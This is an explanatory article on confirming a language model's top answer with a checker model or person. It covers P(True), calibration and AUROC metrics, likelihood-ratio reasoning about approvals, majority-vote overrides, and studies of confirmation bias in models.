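# Confirming a language model's top answer: when the check repeats the error and distorts confidence

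## What does it mean to confirm a model's top answer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so people who depend on those answers need a way to tell which ones to trust. A common way is to show a checker only the top answer, meaning the one the model ranks highest, and ask whether it is correct. This is called a confirming check, and the model that produced the answer is called the solver. The checker may be the same model in a fresh conversation, a different model, or a person.

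The check takes one extra call, needs no training, and works on models that outsiders can reach only through a text box. The value of an approval depends on how the top answer was selected, which model checks it, and what happens if the check rejects it.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a solver is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.48, Canberra 0.41, and Melbourne 0.11 (the numbers are invented). Sydney is the top answer, so the checker receives the question, the line "Proposed answer: Sydney", and a request to reply True or False. If the checker gives True a probability of 0.70, the system reports Sydney at 70% confidence or marks it as verified. The checker's prompt doesn't mention Canberra, even though the solver gave it almost as much probability as Sydney.

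Here the option probabilities put Sydney on top. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, spells out how to compute them for multiple-choice questions. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The score of an option $a$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$s(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

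Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities that add up to one, and the option with the highest probability is the top answer. Each extra token adds a negative term to the score, so longer options tend to score lower. To correct for this, many researchers divide the score by the option's length $L$, which can change the top answer.

When a question has no list of options, one way to get a top answer is to ask the solver the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and take the majority answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this vote and tried up to 40 samples per question, with better results at the higher numbers. The other way is to ask once and treat the response as the top answer, as most chatbot users do. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek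 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked for one short answer to each trivia question and then, in a second call, for the probability that this answer was true.

The checker can be the solver itself, another model, or a person. Phalod had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters check their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and distinguished three kinds of checker: the solver itself, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. Human checkers are also fallible. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), 475 paid participants with web access judged single sentences from answers by the Gemini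 model. Individual judgments matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and majority votes matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI checker with a search engine reached 87.7%.

The verdict also comes in several forms. Lu and colleagues had the checker reason in writing and then answer "correct" or "incorrect". Phalod used no written reasoning, and instead took the probabilities of True and False as the next token and divided the first by their sum. Others ask for a percentage, or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) did alongside the True/False method. These numbers depend somewhat on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8, in one direction or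 the other, for between 4% and 9% of answers.

### What the verdict is for

A system can do four things with the verdict.

- It can report the checker's probability to the user as a confidence.
- It can abstain, meaning that it withholds answers with low confidence or passes them to someone else. Jain and colleagues sent the 280 sentences on which their AI checker was least sure, out of 1,918, to human judges, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.
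- It can resample. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the solver produced new answers until the checker approved one, up to ten attempts, and the last attempt stood if none passed.
- It can revise. The checker's prompt in *ODSA* (2026), a system that divides problem-solving among several prompted roles, demands either the single word "VERIFIED" or a corrected answer.

In all four, an approval leaves the answer exactly as it was. Accuracy over all questions can move only through rejections:

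$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{wrong answers rejected and repaired} - \text{right answers rejected and spoiled}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a checker approves all 70 correct answers along with 25 of the 30 wrong ones. Checking alone leaves accuracy at 70%. If the system revises the five rejected answers and corrects three, accuracy rises to 73%. If it withholds those five instead, it is right on 70 of the 95 questions it answers, or about 74%, but it has produced no more correct answers. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the accuracy of approved answers and the solver's overall accuracy the verifier gain. A checker that approves everything doesn't change accuracy, though it may greatly increase people's trust in the answers.

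### Three neighbouring methods

In blind re-solving, the checker gets the question without the top answer, works out its own, and someone compares the two. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* to vet newly written test problems, reasoning that a checker that has not seen the proposed answer cannot simply approve it. The precaution is meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea one already has and to neglect evidence against it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found a preference for confirming tests in all 11 language models it examined on a rule-guessing task.

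Some checks fall between showing the model its full solution and hiding it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote questions about their own solution, answered each separately, and only then judged the solution against those answers. They caught 59% of the faulty solutions, compared with 55% when the full solution stayed in view throughout, and raised no more false alarms.

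Comparing candidates means showing the checker several rival answers at once. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) found that two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, ranked their own solutions better when they scored them in groups than one at a time. Some wrong solutions kept outranking right ones no matter how often the models repeated the scoring.

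Voting uses no checker and treats agreement among samples as the evidence. It fails when the samples share a mistake. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight matched all three additional samples.

### P(True), and the hope that checking is easier

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the present form of the confirming check. The prompt repeats the question, adds a proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The researchers tested this with questions on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, sentence completion and programming. They used models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly without the later training that turns a language model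 into a chat assistant.

For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. P(True) was near 50% for typical answers when the prompt contained no worked examples, but became much more trustworthy with twenty examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. For models of every size, smaller models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong.

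Kadavath and colleagues checked answers drawn at random from the model's distribution, whereas Phalod and many others check the model's top answer. People overlook this difference when they cite the Kadavath work as support for confirming top answers. Random draws include mistakes to which the solver gives little probability, and those are presumably easier to catch than a mistake it ranks above every other answer.

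The advantage of answers with high P(True) grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues connected this with the intuition that verifying is often easier than generating. A cubic equation illustrates the intuition well. Solving $x^3 - 7x^2 + 4x + 12 = 0$ takes a method or a run of trial values, but checking $x = 6$ takes one line: $216 - 252 + 24 + 12 = 0$. The same check rules out $x = 5$, which gives $-18$. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) states the general point that anyone who has a checker also has a solver, because they can propose candidates and test them one after another, so the gap between the two is the computation the search takes. The P versus NP question, a famous open problem in computer science, is whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies the same intuition to difficult scientific problems.

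But substituting an answer into a condition tests only that condition. If the question had asked for the largest root, $x = 2$ would pass ($8 - 28 + 8 + 12 = 0$) and still be wrong. To catch such errors, the *ODSA* prompt instructs the checker to assume the answer is wrong, test it against every condition, look for a counterexample, check that it answers the question asked, and finally work out its own solution.

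Many answers can't be checked by substitution, as the solution to an equation can. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates computational problems like the equation from matters of taste and from plain facts. "Is Paris the capital of France?" may be easier than "What is the capital of France?", but only in the way that recognising a name is easier than recalling it. The researchers trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, and found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. After further training on changed versions of the facts, the models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm an answer they approved both the new one and the old one. This is a problem for a confirming check, which presents one answer at a time and so never reveals the contradiction.

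A confirming check is also always done without the correct answer, which can make the checker's judgment less accurate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had the model DeepSeek v3 grade solutions to hard mathematics problems. When its prompt included the reference answer, its grades agreed almost perfectly with the true ones, at 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement was only 0.72 without the reference.

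### Measuring confidence

A yes/no verdict is either right or wrong, but a probability has to be judged by other measures. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. For example, a calibrated model is right on four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The example below uses ten made-up answers, six of them correct.

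| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For the table, that gives $0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.083 + 0.3 \times 0.217 = 0.17$. Stated confidence is 17 points too high on average, and it is too high in every bin. Confidence can also be too low. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash gave its answers an average P(True) of 0.78, but 91% of them were correct.

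Papers compute ECE differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten equal-width bins and count the confidence in every option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues more broadly that ECE comes from classifier evaluation and misses much of what goes wrong in language models' output.

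The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the table, each correct answer at 0.95 contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, while the wrong answer at 0.95 contributes $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. The ten contributions add up to 2.405, so the score is 0.24. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 for every answer would score 0.25.

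Suppose the model had instead given a confidence of 0.6 for all ten answers. Its ECE would be zero and its Brier score slightly lower, but its confidence would not help anyone tell correct answers from wrong ones. Ranking ability is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUROC is 0.69 for the table's answers and would be 0.5 if every confidence were 0.6. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence in the table would reduce the ECE from 0.17 to 0.04 without changing the AUROC.

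Real checks can also make confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated. When Phalod had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B check its own answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, AUROC was 0.77, up from 0.56 with the length-adjusted option probability, but ECE worsened from 0.12 to 0.27.

The risk-coverage curve is a natural way to evaluate a system that may abstain. It plots the error rate among the answers kept (risk) against the share kept (coverage), adding answers from most to least confident. In the table, keeping the four most confident answers gives a 25% error rate at 40% coverage, keeping seven gives 29% at 70%, and keeping all ten gives 40% at 100%. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the answers, so a checker can have a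 good curve even when the confidence percentages it reports are badly wrong.

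## How much does a checker's approval tell you?

Suppose a solver answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A lenient checker that approves 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones passes 570 correct answers and 280 wrong ones, so 67% of the 850 answers it approves are correct. That is only seven percentage points above the solver's original 60%. A strict checker that approves the same 95% of correct answers but only 10% of wrong ones passes 570 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so 93% of the answers it approves are correct.

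The general rule needs three numbers: the solver's accuracy $p$, the true acceptance rate $t$ and the false acceptance rate $f$. Correct and approved answers make up a share $pt$ of all answers, and wrong but approved ones a share $(1-p)f$. Bayes' rule divides the correct approvals by all approvals:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Odds make this simpler. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. Dividing the formula above by its counterpart for wrong answers cancels the denominator and leaves

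$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})}}_{\text{odds after approval}} = \underbrace{\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{t}{f}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

The lenient checker's likelihood ratio is $0.95/0.70 \approx 1.36$, so its approval raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.04, a probability of 67%. The strict checker's ratio is 9.5, so its approval raises the odds from 1.5 to 14.25, a probability of 93%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calls multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio the verification odds law and builds a theory of reliable problem-solving on it. If a checker's ratio is 1, its approval leaves the odds unchanged, however confident the wording.

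The two checkers treat correct answers identically, so a test that used only correct answers could not tell them apart. The solver's accuracy matters as well:

| Solver accuracy | Right after a lenient approval | Right after a strict approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 51% |
| 30% | 37% | 80% |
| 60% | 67% | 93% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

On questions that the solver usually gets wrong, even answers approved by the strict checker are right only about half the time. The table also holds the checker's rates fixed as the solver improves, which is optimistic. Iyengar (2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*) found that wrong programs from stronger models pass a fixed set of tests more often than those from weaker models, so anyone who changes the solver should measure the checker's rates again.

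A rejection can be more informative than an approval. The lenient checker rejects 150 answers, of which 120 are wrong, so a rejected answer has a 20% chance of being right. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.36, while a rejection divides them by 6.

### What happens if the system reports 95%

The lenient checker approves 95% of correct answers, but only 67% of the answers it approves are correct. A developer who confuses these two rates might label every approved answer "95% confident". That label overstates accuracy by 28 percentage points, so the expected calibration error over the approved answers is 0.28.

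The 95% labels have a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for a constant confidence of 0.5. Labelling the approved answers 67% instead would reduce the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.22. With the strict checker, the 95% label would be off by less than two percentage points, so you can't judge the label without knowing the checker's false acceptance rate.

### What a second approval adds

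How much a second approval adds depends on whether the two checkers make the same errors. Suppose a second lenient checker looks at the 850 approved answers. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it approves 95% of the 570 correct answers and 70% of the 280 wrong ones, so 73% of the answers with two approvals are right. The odds that such an answer is right are $1.5 \times 1.36 \times 1.36 \approx 2.76$. If the second checker repeats the first one's verdicts, it approves all 850 again, and the share of right answers stays at 67%.

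The ratios can be multiplied only if the checks are conditionally independent, which means that among wrong answers, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the other, and the same holds among correct answers. Two decent checkers will often agree simply because both approve most correct answers, and this agreement is harmless. Problems arise when wrong answers look plausible to both checkers.

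Confidence grows quickly when independent checks approve an answer. In an example by Aksu, a solver's answer starts with a 55% chance of being right, and each check has a likelihood ratio of 4. Five approvals bring the chance of error below one in a thousand. But Aksu also proves that checks that all read the same evidence, however many there are, can't support a better decision than the best one available from that evidence. A fresh conversation with the same model gives the checker a clean context but no new facts about the question.

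The rule for combining verdicts also matters, even when the checks are independent. Suppose each call to the lenient checker has a 70% chance of approving any wrong answer and a 95% chance of approving any correct one. A majority vote over nine calls approves 90% of wrong answers and nearly all correct ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.11, and only 62% of approved answers are right, less than after a single call. This happens because majority voting makes each answer's usual verdict more likely, and here wrong answers usually get approved. Requiring all nine calls to approve would raise the share of approved answers that are right to 96%, but would also reject 37% of the correct answers.

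Iyengar derives the exact condition. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the true and false acceptance rates of a majority over $k$ calls. On a given question, extra calls lower the share of correct answers among the approved ones when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

that is, when voting inflates false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar tested this on published verdicts from eight language-model judges, drawing a random judge for each call. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The likelihood ratio slipped from 1.84 to 1.79, so eight extra calls bought nothing. The judges shared their mistakes: at least six of the eight approved a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

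On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls did help. The checker accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. When the system chose among 64 candidate answers, using nine calls instead of one raised its accuracy by 4.8 points. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on whether most judges reject the typical wrong answer, and finding that out for a new task requires labelled examples.

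### Verifier gain

Subtracting the solver's accuracy from the accuracy of approved answers gives Lu and colleagues' verifier gain in terms of the same three numbers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(t-f)}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The gain is 7 points for the lenient checker and 33 points for the strict one. It is positive whenever the checker approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. It shrinks toward zero when the solver is almost always right or almost always wrong.

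Checker accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for the gain. The gain depends on whether the checker catches errors, but a checker can be accurate just by agreeing with a good solver. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, and its gain is zero. A stricter checker that approves 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones is right only 81% of the time, yet 98.6% of the answers it approves are correct, a gain of nearly 9 points.

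Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the improvement from rejection sampling, which means resampling until the checker approves an answer. Verifier gain strongly predicted the improvement, but checker accuracy did not predict it reliably. This is to be expected because, if every attempt has the same chance $p$ of being right, the accepted answer is right exactly as often as approved answers in general. Few attempts are needed with the strict checker, which approves 61% of all answers and so has a 99% chance of approving at least one of the first five.

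But questions differ in difficulty, so the prediction can fail. If the solver's 60% accuracy comes from 600 questions it always gets right and 400 it always gets wrong, the strict checker's approvals are still 93% correct on the first attempt, and its verifier gain is still 33 points. Resampling gains nothing, though, because new attempts at the 400 hard questions only produce more wrong answers until the checker approves one or the attempts run out.

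Real solvers fall between these extremes. In the data that Iyengar used, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The close match that Lu and colleagues found is therefore an empirical result about their models and benchmarks, and may not hold elsewhere. *ROC-n-reroll*, a theoretical study with experiments on Qwen and Llama models, instead analyzes each question separately. It proves that accuracy on a question depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the approval threshold changes.

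None of this affects a system that withholds rejected answers and never resamples.

### When should a verdict overturn a vote?

Often the top answer has won a vote among several samples, and a checker then favours a rival answer. The vote is evidence too, so the verdict has to outweigh it. Agrawal and colleagues turned this into a criterion. Let $\rho(v)$ be the odds that an answer with $v$ votes is correct. Approval multiplies the challenger's odds by the checker's likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, so the challenger should win only if $\Lambda\,\rho(v_c) > \rho(v_m)$, where $v_c$ and $v_m$ are the votes for the challenger and the majority answer. Rearranged:

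$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

The odds come from four samples per problem on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using three open solvers of 4 to 12 billion parameters. In the development data, answers with one, two and three votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time. The odds of being right are therefore about 3.5 for an answer with three votes and about 0.107 for an answer with one. To overturn a 3–1 split, the checker's verdict must have a likelihood ratio above 32.4.

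This threshold is higher than the one Bayes' rule gives. The criterion raises the challenger's odds but leaves the majority's odds unchanged. At most one of the two answers can be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the majority. If the checker is equally likely to approve a wrong challenger whatever the true answer is, the challenger becomes more probable than the majority once $\Lambda$ exceeds the ratio of the two *probabilities*, $77.8/9.7 \approx 8$.

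| Vote split | Majority answer right | Challenger right | Ratio needed, Agrawal and colleagues | Ratio needed, allowing for only one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 77.8% | 9.7% | 32.4 | 8.0 |
| 2–1–1 | 51.1% | 9.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 2–2 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows how rough the estimates are, since two rival answers can't both be right 51.1% of the time. That figure combines ties with 2–1–1 splits. When Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated the bars for each kind of split, the bar for 3–1 splits was 51.9 on GSM8K, 27.9 on MATH-500 and 3.6 on JEEBench, a set of difficult entrance-exam questions.

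Their results fit a lower bar, though the cases are few. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model much larger than the solvers, as the checker, the measured likelihood ratio on MATH-500 was 11.8, well short of 27.9. They still overturned five 3–1 majorities, and all five changes were right. On GSM8K, 14 such changes corrected ten wrong answers and replaced two right ones. Part of the explanation is that the checker had also faulted the majority's solution in these cases, which is further evidence against it. When the solvers checked themselves, the ratio stayed below 2, too low on either calculation to do more than break a tie.

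A confirming check examines only the majority answer, so it can cast doubt on that answer without supporting any particular rival. Suppose the lenient checker rejects the winner of a 3–1 vote. The winner's chance of being right falls from 78% to 37%, while the other answer's rises from 10% to 28%. Switching would be a mistake because the winner is still more likely to be right. But there is a 36% chance that both are wrong, so withholding the answer might be sensible.

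Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a model produces the correct answer even though its majority vote is wrong. They gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and took a vote over 16 responses. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among those responses only 43% of the time. They then drew eight more responses from the same model and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When seven of the eight had to agree, the answer never changed. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When six of eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong.

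A weak checker may not improve on the majority vote, even if it intervenes only when the vote is close. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested this on workflow planning, with 1,105 cases in which the sampled plans disagreed. When the vote was lopsided, correct majorities far outnumbered errors that the checker could repair, so intervening there was harmful. The checker didn't reliably beat the majority in close votes either, even though a close majority is easier to beat.

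### Why a weak approval can still help a system abstain

Choosing between two answers to one question requires a verdict strong enough to reverse their order. Deciding which questions to leave unanswered requires much less. A verdict helps with abstention if approved answers are right more often than rejected ones. The lenient checker easily meets this condition, since 67% of the answers it approves are right, compared with 20% of those it rejects. Withholding its 150 rejected answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 33% and leaves 85% of questions answered. For a yes/no verdict, AUROC is $0.5 + (t-f)/2$, which is 0.625 for the lenient checker and 0.925 for the strict one.

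Whether to withhold an answer depends on how the penalty for abstaining compares with the penalty for an error. Chow's rule, which Aksu applies to checkers, is to answer only if the probability of being right exceeds $1 - c_{\text{abstain}}/c_{\text{error}}$. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.4 times the penalty for an error, the threshold is 60%, and the system should give the approved answers and withhold the rejected ones. If it is only a tenth, the threshold is 90%, and a lenient checker's approval is no longer enough to justify answering.

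Abstaining too readily can also do harm. Iyengar examined a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A language model served as the checker and rated each proposed fix. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the fixes rated above 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The share fell because the checker blocked some good fixes, and the benchmark gives no credit for withholding bad ones.

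A weak verdict is more useful when combined with the solver's own confidence, provided the two are conditionally independent. If the lenient checker rejects an answer at 90% confidence, that answer drops to 60%. This puts it just below an answer that started at 55% and rose to 62% when the checker approved it. When the solver checks itself, however, its confidence and its verdict may come from the same misunderstanding, and multiplying the odds then counts that misunderstanding twice.

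A checker may help a system decide when to abstain partly by recognising easy questions. In the same software data, the checker's average score for an issue correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it. Its AUROC was 0.79 across all fixes but 0.75 among fixes for the same issue. The difference helps a system decide which issues to leave alone, but not which of two fixes for the same issue to choose.

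## Why do checkers accept wrong answers?

People often treat two explanations as one. The first is that seeing the answer biases the checker toward it, so the checker approves an answer it would not have produced on its own. The second is that the checker shares the solver's mistake and would have given the same wrong answer if asked the question without seeing the solver's answer.

Hiding the proposed answer helps distinguish these two causes. Suppose a checker approves Sydney as the capital of Australia, and is then asked for the capital without being shown an answer. If the proposed answer had swayed the checker, it should now often say Canberra, and comparing the two answers exposes the error. If the checker shares the mistake, it says Sydney again and the error goes undetected.

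Some checkers are also lenient and approve most answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60–65% of the errors made by the three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) were approvals of wrong answers. Leniency is hard to tell apart from the pull of a shown answer, because both lead a checker to approve whatever it is shown, and both disappear when the answer is hidden.

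### Wason's number triples

The idea of a pull toward an existing answer comes from psychology. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. An experimenter told them whether each one fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will hear yes for 8-10-12 and for every other triple that fits the guess. To learn that the guess is too narrow, they have to try a triple that breaks it, such as 1-2-3.

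Six people named the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. The six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that agreed with it. Those whose first attempt was wrong had proposed 0.24.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that positive testing, which means testing cases that fit your guess, isn't necessarily a bias. If you guess "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing by two", then 1-5-20 fits your guess but breaks the rule, so testing it refutes your guess. Positive testing fails in Wason's task because the rule is broader than most people's guesses. Positive tests can also expose wrong answers. Substituting $x = 5$ into the cubic equation from earlier is a positive test, since it assumes the answer and looks at what follows, and it exposes the error in one line.

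### The same game with language models

*Failing to Falsify* adapted Wason's task to language models. Each game started with a triple of numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "descending". In each of 45 rounds, the model gave its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple, and was told whether that triple fit. Eleven model configurations played 80 games each: Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, plus GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-70B.

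In one example from the paper, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the model is given 12, −36, −36 to start. It guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, is told that both fit the rule, and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have refuted the guess.

To measure the bias, the researchers had another model translate each guess into a short program and ran the next proposed triple through it. They then divided the number of triples that contradicted the guess by the number that fit it, the same ratio Wason used. All eleven contestants scored below 1, from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with written reasoning to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without it. The contestants found the hidden rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to find it more often.

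That correlation needs careful interpretation, because written reasoning raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models while lowering their ratios. Qwen3-32B went from solving 33% of games to 41% as its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So a model can get better at the task while testing its guesses in a more one-sided way.

Trying to remove the bias gives better evidence that it matters. The researchers borrowed two instructions from studies of people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of an example and try a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal asks for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't, and replaces yes and no with neutral labels. With these instructions, the average success rate of the six models that reasoned in writing rose from 42% to 56%. The other five improved only from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13%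 with Dual-Goal.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, and gave it competition mathematics problems. Whenever it answered incorrectly, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained model eventually solved 60% of AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the original model. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the figures were 40% and 30%. Qwen3-32B also improved, but by too little to rule out chance.

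This is encouraging for error correction, but it gives little evidence about error detection, because the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and a checker has to find that out itself.

This game differs more broadly from a confirming check because the model in the game chooses an experiment and gets a reliable reply from outside, while a checker has only the question, the proposed answer and whatever it can work out. A model could be bad at choosing experiments yet good at judging answers. *Failing to Falsify* separates selecting evidence from evaluating a claim that someone has already presented. These tasks overlap when a checker reasons in writing, because it then chooses which steps to recompute and which facts to recall, and may choose only those that favour the answer.

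### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model is more likely to keep its first answer when it can see it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked for a final answer, either leaving the first answer in view or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious other model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

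Across the kinds of advice, the model changed an average of 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice was blank and its answer was visible, it never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, even though this added no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see.

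In another version, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes swapped its answer for the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. On a question this easy, the model's knowledge usually outweighed its tendency to accept the answer already given.

The pull also depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer about equally often whether the first answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). In a related effect called ownership bias, models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A confirming check usually puts the answer into a fresh conversation as a "proposed answer" with no author, so it is doubtful how much of the pull that Kumaran and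 colleagues measured carries over.

Their data also contain evidence for the other explanation. When its earlier answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model was in effect solving the question again. The published averages imply that it changed only about 12% of its answers, although its sampling was quite random. It was wrong on roughly a quarter of the questions, so even if every change had corrected an error, it would have repeated about half of its wrong answers without seeing them.

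A checker that explains its verdict may also work backwards from the answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that models often write plausible reasoning to support an answer they already have. Accuracy fell as the researchers removed traces of the supplied answers from the prompt. Those answers were helpful, so the experiment doesn't show whether models argue as readily for wrong ones.

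### When the belief is already there

A model can also favour an answer that nobody has shown it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. Chain-of-thought reasoning means having the model write out its steps before it answers. The researchers first recorded the probability $P_i$ that a model gave to each of the $n$ options of a multiple-choice question without any reasoning. They took these probabilities as the model's prior belief, and measured its strength by the normalized entropy

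$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. The solver with 0.48 on Sydney, 0.41 on Canberra and 0.11 on Melbourne has an entropy of 0.87, a weak belief. With 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 the entropy would be 0.35.

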